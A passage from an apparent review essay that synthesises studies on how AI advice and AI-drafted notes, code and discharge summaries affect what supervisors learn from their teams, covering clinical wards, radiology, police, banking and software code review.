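If only the junior doctor in the pneumonia case sees the draft, the consultant won't learn of the twelve-year-old letter about a clot unless she mentions it. He may also mistake the draft's diagnosis for her own opinion.

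If both of them see the draft, he can read about the letter and notice where her account differs from the text. But everything in the draft is then shared information, which had an advantage in the older pooling experiments. If each person has the same 40% chance as before of mentioning a fact they know, a fact in the draft comes up 64% of the time because either of them can mention it, while the swollen calf, which only one of them knows about, still comes up 40% of the time. Discussing the draft could also take up time in which the junior might have mentioned the leg.

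If only the consultant sees the software's draft, the junior has to reach her own diagnosis. The consultant then has two separately formed opinions, and their agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right. However, the software can't help the junior while she is examining the patient.

Shi and colleagues point out that a display that helps peers keep track of each other's work can become a monitoring tool in a hierarchy. Juniors may overrule fewer of the AI's recommendations if they know the consultant can see each one they overrule.

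### Intensive-care teams with an adaptive ventilator

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few team studies with working clinicians. The researchers observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock. The AI system was a ventilator that continuously adjusts breathing support using data from the patient. All participants had worked with it for at least six months, but no team had worked together before.

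A coder watched the recordings and noted each time someone asked a colleague for information, looked for it on the ventilator's screen, proposed a new diagnostic hypothesis, or spoke up (voiced a doubt or contradicted a colleague). Two intensive-care specialists scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a worse half.

The better teams differed from the others in what people did immediately after consulting the ventilator. They didn't consult it, question colleagues or speak up significantly more often. In the table below, a value above 1.96 means that the second action followed the first more often than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means that it followed less often.

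| First action | Next action | Better teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it is based on information from a machine. In one of their examples, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis by pointing to the ventilator's breathing curves and adding that the right lung doesn't sound clear. A supervisor could check both points within seconds.

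The negative values for asking a colleague may have little to do with colleagues, because questions tend to come in runs. Someone who asks whether the patient's pulse was slow on arrival will often ask another question next, so any other kind of action is less likely to follow immediately.

The positive results also call for caution. Skilled clinicians may simply be better at both reading a ventilator and treating patients. The ventilator showed readings without offering a diagnosis, so it was more like the screens that organise facts than a drafted assessment. "Speaking up" here meant disagreeing with a colleague, not questioning the AI. The results also don't separate juniors from seniors, so they can't show whether the ventilator helped anyone contradict a superior.

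Bienefeld and colleagues worry that people could "hide behind the technology" and not voice their own equally valid doubts. A junior might then report everything on the screen but not mention the calf.

### Whether groups question AI advice more than individuals do

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether several people catch more AI errors than one person. The researchers asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Some decided alone, and others discussed each defendant in a chat room until their group agreed.

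Groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy, perhaps because the extra good advice groups accepted made up for the extra bad advice. Groups also gave the program more credit for correct decisions than individuals did.

Judging from the chat logs, this seems to have happened because some people used the prediction as a starting point for their own opinion, and some groups used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. Using it as a tiebreaker would be particularly harmful on a ward. If the junior and the nurse disagree about a patient, the consultant has good reason to look more closely, but he will hear that the team agrees if they adopt the software's answer before he arrives.

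Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking relied on the program less, but they were no more accurate. They must have rejected some good advice along with the bad, so relying on the program less did little to improve oversight. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction. That confidence would help a supervisor only if groups are less confident when they overturn a correct one.

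A year later, a team with the same lead researcher tried adding a critic (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Each participant first made a prediction about a defendant, then saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case with the group. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the model's training data. The model was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for those defendants.

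In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 acted as a devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the majority of the group. It either posed questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. The researchers looked at whether groups accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones.

Only the critic that argued against the AI throughout the discussion produced a significant improvement. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. This makes sense if the group trusts the AI too much, since a majority that has already rejected a wrong prediction doesn't need to be challenged. However, the improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendants covered by the AI's training data. The critic did not clearly help with the defendants for whom the AI was least reliable, where a supervisor would most want help.

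Groups with this critic made the best decisions in the experiment but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A hospital that chose between such tools by surveying its staff might well reject the one that led to the best decisions.

Both experiments are now partly of historical interest, because COMPAS and GPT-3.5 are much less capable than current systems. Chiang and colleagues also cite work by Zheng and co-authors in which an AI could discuss and vote on equal terms with people. The people still gave it a secondary role because it took part poorly in the discussion. They may treat a current language model differently, since it can follow a conversation far better.

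The evidence so far gives no reason to expect groups to question AI advice more than individuals do, but it comes from online participants who all read the same facts about a stranger. In a hospital, a junior doctor who has examined a patient has her own grounds for disagreeing, and the consultant can go and see the patient. The finding seems most relevant to meetings where everyone works from the same file and nobody has recently seen the patient.

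### Whether members share what only they know

To find out whether AI advice makes people keep facts to themselves, researchers have to give group members different facts, as in the pooling experiments. Two recent experiments put a language model into such groups as a facilitator to manage the discussion. The model had neither the facts about the options nor the right answer.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran the larger experiment, with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event. Each member's briefing contained only some of the 30 facts. If a favourable fact counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the best city scored 6 on the full set of facts and the runner-up scored 2. But in every member's briefing the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2,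 so all five members started with a reason to prefer the runner-up.

Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message reminding them that people might hold different information. Others had a facilitator, either a person without special training or GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds.

| | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups where every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
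| Groups where the facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The model seems to have raised the count mostly by getting people to contribute who would otherwise have added nothing. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

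The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the bottom row could be due to chance, and the model's groups chose the best city far less often than the facts they had mentioned would justify. Alsobay and colleagues found that a group's choice was more strongly associated with what it had heard about the runner-up than about the best city. This suggests that hearing the decisive fact may not be enough for a supervisor to decide well. Even if the junior mentioned the calf, a team that had already settled on pneumonia could give it too little weight.

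*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that only they had. GPT-5 followed the chat and intervened when it scored an intervention as likely to help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group was agreeing too quickly. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

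| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed on the right candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Unshared facts mentioned about the right candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Even in the best condition, groups left out more than half of the six unshared facts. Only the groups that received messages together mentioned significantly more of them than the groups with no facilitator.

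Facilitation may have improved decisions here and not in the earlier experiment because GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and because it chose when to post instead of posting on a timer. Another possible reason is that the task was easier in one respect. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started out divided and had to compare what they knew. The team treating the breathless woman is in the same harder position as the groups choosing a city, because everyone's first impression is pneumonia.

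Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers counted success. A group was correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of these groups may have had a majority for the right candidate anyway and then been persuaded to agree fully. For a supervisor, this would also have a drawback, because a lone dissenter is one of the clearest warning signs.

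Neither experiment shows how advice affects a group whose members hold different facts. Chiang's participants received advice but all held the same facts, and these groups received no advice. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, call the science of such teams "in its infancy". They cite earlier research by Shaikh and Cruz in which people working alongside an AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task and elaborated less on what they knew. If they elaborated less to each other, facts that only one member held might go unmentioned. But the commentary describes the finding in one place as a change in how team members communicate and in another as shallow exchanges with the AI, so it does not establish that colleagues told each other less.

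The city task shows how advice could do harm. An AI that had read any one member's briefing and added up the points would have recommended the runner-up, confirming all five members' first impression. The drafted pneumonia assessment could likewise confirm the ward team's first impression.

Researchers could test this with a small change to Córdova's experiment. They would give the software the ratings that all three members share and have it recommend a candidate, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The recommendation would be shown to nobody, to one member or to all three, and the researchers would count how many unshared facts each group mentioned. If advice makes people share less, the count should fall even when the recommendation is right.

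### Private and shared messages

Córdova and colleagues made the most direct comparison between private and shared AI output. In each condition, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate. With so few groups, the true difference could still be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction. Groups that received messages together mentioned slightly more unshared facts than groups whose members received them privately, but this difference could be due to chance.

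The two versions may have worked in different ways. For the same number of messages and topics, groups with private facilitators repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often as groups with no facilitator. They didn't bring out significantly more unshared facts, but they reached the right decision as often as the groups that received messages together. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped members make better use of the facts they heard, for instance by restating information that went against a member's first choice, but they say this needs testing.

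Participants preferred the shared version, rating it higher on seven of eight questions, including whether it encouraged people to share information. Some who had received private messages complained that the AI gave each member different responses, and one wished everyone had seen the same information.

A consultant overseeing a junior doctor would have more reason to complain than the three members in the experiment, who each had a private facilitator and were equal in rank. On the ward, the junior may be the only one with the software, and the consultant has to judge her plan without knowing what the software prompted her to consider or which doubts it led her to dismiss. None of these experiments includes a person who must approve the group's decision without having seen what the AI showed its members.

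## Field studies of AI in professional workplaces

Many people, including police managers and senior bankers, have to approve work without seeing what the software showed their colleagues. Researchers who observe these workplaces for months or years can see who asks questions, who can answer them and who is too busy to ask, but they usually can't tell whether the decisions were right. Several of the longest studies also predate current language models, so they are better evidence of how professionals treat software they don't understand than of what today's software does.

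### Three radiology departments with similar tools

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses by 40 radiologists and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were training students and residents as they worked.

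One department used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and did not explain their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the AI's result, and in most of the cases observed, their opinion differed from the AI's.

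| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray, compared with a reference book |
| Hardest part without AI | Finding every nodule (a small spot that may be cancer) | Deciding whether an abnormal area was malignant | Not much, since radiologists considered it straightforward |
| What the AI showed | A circle around each suspected nodule | A shape over each suspected cancer | An age and "normal" or "abnormal", already in the draft report |
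| What radiologists did when they disagreed | Investigated, and regularly changed their diagnosis | Usually dismissed the AI's result after a brief look | Did not investigate |

When the AI circled something unexpected on a lung scan, the radiologists zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans, and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to distinguish nodules, which stop abruptly, from blood vessels, which continue from one slice to the next. One radiologist, shown three circles he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another put a case aside when the AI results failed to load, then reluctantly finished it without them.

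The lung tool was as opaque as the others, but radiologists could check its output against the scan. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that AI advice helps when people can check it. When the tool circled a spot on a CT scan, the radiologist could often tell whether the tool was right by scrolling through the images. Breast radiologists looking at a shape marked on a mammogram faced the question they already found hardest, and they often couldn't answer it from the images.

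Breast radiologists also had less time, typically assessing over 100 patients a day and spending under three minutes on each. After years of seeing the software mark harmless tissue, they dismissed most of its marks as false positives. But the lung tool also marked many areas that radiologists had not, so false alarms alone don't explain why one department investigated and the other didn't.

In published tests, the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time. In the hospital, its age estimate differed from the radiologist's in most cases. These findings are compatible because two estimates can differ by a year and still both fall within the normal range. One radiologist wondered whether she was the one misreading bone ages. She couldn't find out which bones the software had given weight to, and had only the one X-ray to consult. According to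 Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

The study can't show whether ignoring the AI harmed patients, because it lacked data on long-term outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. The AI may have been right not to mark it, but confirming that would require data on the patient's later health.

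These radiologists used the software themselves, so they knew when it disagreed with them. But if a radiologist overrules the software and reports only her conclusion, the doctor who ordered the scan may not know about the disagreement, which is a possible warning sign.

### People who pass on results they cannot explain

In other workplaces, one group of staff handles the software and another acts on the first group's reports. The Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm to predict where and when crimes would occur. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes a new job that resulted, the intelligence officer. A later paper led by Waardenburg, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, draws on 31 months of fieldwork to examine how these officers translated the predictions for police management.

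At first the officers only passed the predictions on, then they began to interpret them, and finally they decided what management should see. They tried to understand how the algorithm reached its predictions, but concluded that they never could and substituted their own judgement.

The managers never learned the reasons for the algorithm's output, because the officers didn't know them either. But an officer who recommends a neighbourhood from his own knowledge can explain why, and a manager can question him. The danger is that the manager mistakes the recommendation for the algorithm's and trusts it because of the algorithm's record.

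When a banking team relies on software to produce an analysis, its members may no longer be able to challenge the result. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) draws on two years of observing four groups in an investment bank. It examines "black boxing", in which people trust a tool without understanding how it works, and identifies two ways the groups validated their financial analyses.

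A banker can validate an analysis by confirming that the inputs are correct and the result looks plausible, without understanding how the software produced it. Suppose a senior banker asks why a company's valuation has risen since last week. A junior who understands the calculation can name the assumption responsible, which the senior can then dispute, but one who has treated the tool as a black box can only report that one input changed and the valuation went up. If the senior doesn't understand the tool either, neither of them can question the assumption behind the increase.

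Seniors might also ask juniors about the tool itself, since younger staff often try new software first. Katherine Kellogg and colleagues examined this idea in *Novice risk work* (2025). In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had recently used GPT-4 to work on a business problem in an experiment, and asked them how they would deal with managers' concerns about the risks of generative AI.

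The juniors' suggestions often rested on a shallow understanding of what the AI system could do. They tended to propose changing how people worked on a single project rather than changing the system or how the firm deployed it. A senior who relied on this advice could feel informed without learning where the system was likely to fail. The juniors had little experience with GPT-4 at the time, and their successors have had years of practice with better models. The study also consists of interviews with juniors, so it doesn't show what their seniors learned from them.

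### What reasoning cues added in intensive care

Software sometimes gives a supervisor more to ask about. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) first looked at how doctors treat sepsis without AI. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Two researchers joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds at four hospitals in one American academic system.

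The teams usually had four to ten members and saw five to ten patients in about two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and recommended a plan, the group discussed it, and the attending physician or an advanced practice provider approved it. Guidelines largely settle the first steps in treating sepsis, but decisions about how much fluid to give, or when to withdraw a treatment, depended heavily on the individual doctor. When doctors were uncertain, they often gave a small amount of a treatment and watched the response, so they got some of the most useful information only after making the decision.

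The researchers then built displays from eight kinds of "reasoning cue", or pieces of information that might affect a doctor's thinking. These included unusual features of the case, risk scores, the treatments other doctors had chosen for similar patients, and direct recommendations. The participants were 25 fellows, doctors who had finished residency and were just beginning to make decisions independently. Each worked alone over Zoom and prepared recommendations for four real patients as if for a morning round. They saw a different AI display for each of three patients and none for the fourth.

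For a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid, every AI display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 went on to give them. Simply mentioning a treatment could make a fellow consider it, whatever else the display showed about it.

Another display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, although her notes said her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the display spent extra time on the contradiction. They concluded that the valve problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre.

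The heart valve case is a good example of software giving a supervisor more to question. An attending who asks about the valve would hear what the fellow found and why she decided it didn't matter, and could then check the scan report. In the diuretics case, the attending might learn less, because the fellow could present the drug as her own idea.

Neither result shows that the cues improved treatment, since the researchers didn't score the decisions. According to the patients' records, the woman's doctors gave her more than a litre of fluid and the man's gave him no diuretics at that point, but those decisions weren't necessarily right. There were also only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and display.

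Information about other doctors' choices could keep a plan out of the discussion. Some fellows reconsidered a plan when they saw that few doctors had chosen it for similar patients. One was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that". A rare plan may deserve a second look, but it may also suit an unusual patient. If the fellow drops it before the round, the attending won't hear the argument for it.

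Sivaraman and colleagues observed real rounds without AI, and fellows using AI with no round afterward. They therefore didn't see an attending physician question a fellow about a plan that the software had influenced.

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with seven intensive-care nurses and resident doctors in Bristol, England. One nurse said that if a patient's vital signs suggested the ventilator was no longer necessary, staff who wanted to keep using it would almost have to give a rationale. A software alert could therefore help a junior question a senior, by making the senior explain a decision that the team might otherwise leave unexamined. The interviews included no consultants, who might have been less enthusiastic about such alerts.

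Clinicians also tend to ask for evidence when researchers show them designs for AI tools. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency and intensive-care clinicians about mock alerts. Seven of them preferred recommendations linked to evidence.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Even a colleague who could explain everything is little help if nobody has time to ask. Software companies have unusually detailed records of this problem. A programmer who wants to change a company's code usually submits the proposed changes as a pull request. A colleague acting as code reviewer can read it, question the author, ask for corrections and approve it. The company then merges the changes into its product.

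In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI adoption probably caused much of the increase, but the size of its effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against developers having split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

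The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of code reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle and, because these were longer, perhaps three times as much code.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The table below combines these percentages with the growth in volume to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

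| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median code reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, but the code's author then gets no questions to answer.

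The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end of the study period about 90% carried the label. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers weren't obviously approving AI-written code without scrutiny, so the main problem seems to have been the volume.

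Some information may already have been missing when the code reached a reviewer. He and colleagues cite research finding that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their own code. The company's records don't show how often developers couldn't explain their changes.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

Two common measures of quality changed little despite the reduced human review. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly.

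The merge rate shows that the extra work was going into the product and that reviewers weren't rejecting it in large numbers. But it is a poor measure of quality when the review process has changed, because a company that approved every pull request without reading it would have a merge rate of 100%.

The revert rate is more useful because it depends on what happens after merging. If less human review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers should have had to revert more of them. He and colleagues also checked whether developers followed their AI-written changes with repairs, and found that in the next one or two weeks they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The paper reasonably treats these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

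The revert figures are much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, and developers often repair a fault with new code instead. Some faults, such as a security weakness or a design that is hard to modify, may cause no trouble for years. The revert rate is also a proportion, so it can fall while the number of reverts rises. By April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests was 1.8 times as high.

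As in the worked example, finding out requires checking a random sample of the work that raised no concern. Experienced engineers could closely examine merged changes that no person had reviewed, along with a comparison sample from before the AI tools arrived. Records of service failures and security incidents would also help.

Even a low rate of faults wouldn't show that the engineers understood the product. Code review also teaches reviewers how parts of the system work. A company could go a year with few reverts and then have a serious failure in code that no employee can explain.

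### Review in public code repositories

Evidence from other companies and open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such signs, and this rate hardly changed. The median gap in review rates between the two groups was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it.

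The analysis also identifies "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many AI agents at once. The share of their pull requests reviewed by a human fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. However, that share was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so part of the gap predates those tools, though AI may have widened it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people produced with AI closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. These contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, while the reverse was true for work done without AI. This is worrying because people who know a project least usually need the most questioning, though they may have been making smaller or safer changes.

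By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments than pull requests from humans, and took this as a sign that code reviewers engaged with them more. That interpretation depends on who wrote the comments, since review bots wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

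## Comparisons of AI-drafted records with those people write

The written record matters most to people who have nobody to ask, such as a doctor taking over at night or a family doctor who receives a discharge summary, the letter that sums up a hospital stay. Researchers can study omissions in such documents fairly directly by counting the errors in each of two versions of the same document.

### What a note tells a supervisor beyond the facts

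In the pneumonia case, if the junior doctor wrote the note in her own words, the consultant could learn what she found, what she thought worth recording, why she set aside the possibility of a clot and how sure she was. A note that reads "Pneumonia, continue antibiotics" may be just as accurate, but it would give him only her decision.

Some clinicians take care over the wording of AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the notes clinicians filed with drafts by ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and turn it into a note. In one example, the clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to". In another, the clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", so the next reader knows that the seizures start in one part of the brain and that drugs haven't controlled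 them.

People also lose information when they write. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations and found that every note differed materially from its transcript. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The next most common were errors, followed by "hardened uncertainty", as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a concise note can properly leave things out. Still, it is fairer to compare AI drafts with notes like these than with perfect ones.

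### How the software produces a note

An ambient scribe works in four steps, and information can go missing at each of them.

1. A microphone records the consultation. If a doctor sees or feels something and doesn't mention it, the recording won't contain it.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. It can mishear, and drug names and doses are obvious places for trouble.
3. A language model selects material from the transcript and arranges it under the usual headings. It may drop a remark, fill in a heading for which it has no information, or turn a "maybe" into a plain statement.
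4. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it.

*For the record*, a review of this technology, points out that transcription, the second step, only has to be faithful to what people said, whereas writing the note, the third, takes judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely leave out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products and found that all six omitted something and three replaced specific statements with general ones.

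A chart summariser starts from the existing record instead of a conversation. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a Dutch academic hospital, built by the records company Epic on the language model GPT-4o. The model receives the patient's problem list, coded events and selected types of note in chronological order, with instructions to favour clinically relevant information, omit routine details and avoid unsupported inferences. It gets laboratory results, vital signs and scan findings only if somebody mentioned them in a note. The tool therefore couldn't find an abnormal blood result that every doctor had overlooked, which a supervisor might hope for from software that reads the whole chart.

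The AI summaries also varied much less in length than the physicians' own. The physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966, while the AI's averaged 124 and ranged from 68 to 176. A family doctor can guess from a very long letter that the hospital stay was complicated, but the length of the AI summaries gave much less indication of this.

### Discharge summaries by AI and by physicians

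The most detailed error counts come from a University of California, San Francisco study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 Turbo summarized 100 hospital stays of three to six days, using each patient's notes. Twenty-two senior physicians compared these summaries with the ones physicians had written at the time, without knowing which were which.

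| Errors per summary | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented facts | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The AI invented no more information than the physicians did.

The reviewers rated the AI and physician summaries about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the AI summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. Asking staff only which version they preferred would not have revealed the doubling in omissions. Most of the errors were minor, but eleven could have caused permanent harm. The AI made six of these and physicians made five, and ten of the eleven were omissions.

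The reviewers checked both versions against the notes already in the record, so they couldn't credit physicians for knowing things the record didn't contain. If a physician remembered the swollen calf and added it to her summary, the reviewers could count it as an invention because nobody had written it down earlier, and they wouldn't count it as an omission if the AI left it out.

In the Dutch study, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, again without knowing the source. The AI and physician summaries received the same total scores. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. Both rejected nine of the AI summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty AI summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness. Of those, ten lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan.

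Mehri and colleagues report that the raters identified no invented facts. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the raters didn't have the patients' charts and could have noticed only inventions that looked implausible. Omissions were hard to detect for the same reason: the raters could see that a summary had no plan, but not that it should have mentioned an old blood clot. However, the raters were in much the same position as a family doctor, which makes their trust ratings more realistic than their accuracy ratings.

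A smaller German test, *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 AI summaries. The sections on treatment were less than half as long as the physicians', and a third of the summaries got the patient's age wrong. The programmers could prevent that mistake by calculating the age beforehand, but a rule for which parts of a treatment to mention is harder to write.

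These studies tested unedited drafts. At Stanford, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an AI-drafted discharge summary for each of their patients every morning for ten weeks, and could use or ignore it. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented facts in 2%, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). They didn't rate summaries written by colleagues for comparison.

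One of the Stanford omissions made a true statement misleading. The draft said that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent a different problem. A reader would have assumed that the infection still needed treatment. A physician on the unit thought this could cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers saw no risk.

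GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are well behind the best current models, so newer summarisers may do better. Some of the omissions also result from the instruction to be brief. A hospital could change that instruction, but the summaries would then be longer.

### Ambient scribes compared with clinicians

Results for AI scribes conflict more than those for discharge summaries. In a study by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).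 The recordings were fairly demanding. Two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. Raters found them more thorough and better organised, but a little less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes work by Morey and co-authors on 710 emergency visits, in which AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were worse for children.

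The conditions in which clinicians wrote their notes may explain part of the conflict. In the veterans' study, they wrote from a recording, for researchers. The outpatient notes came from ordinary practice, where other patients were waiting. An AI scribe's note might well be better than a hurried note but worse than a careful one. The samples are too small and too different to confirm this, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a scribe, because the scribe will usually replace hurried notes.

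An average score is also a poor guide to how often notes contain serious mistakes. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study that tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The figure falls to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied that information. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. In three earlier audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors.

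### Why missing facts are harder to check than invented ones

Two of those three scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. They had rewritten what the patient said about herself as a doctor's findings. A supervisor who knows the consultation was by telephone can see the error at once. A supervisor who doesn't know can still ask who examined the patient, because the note includes examination findings.

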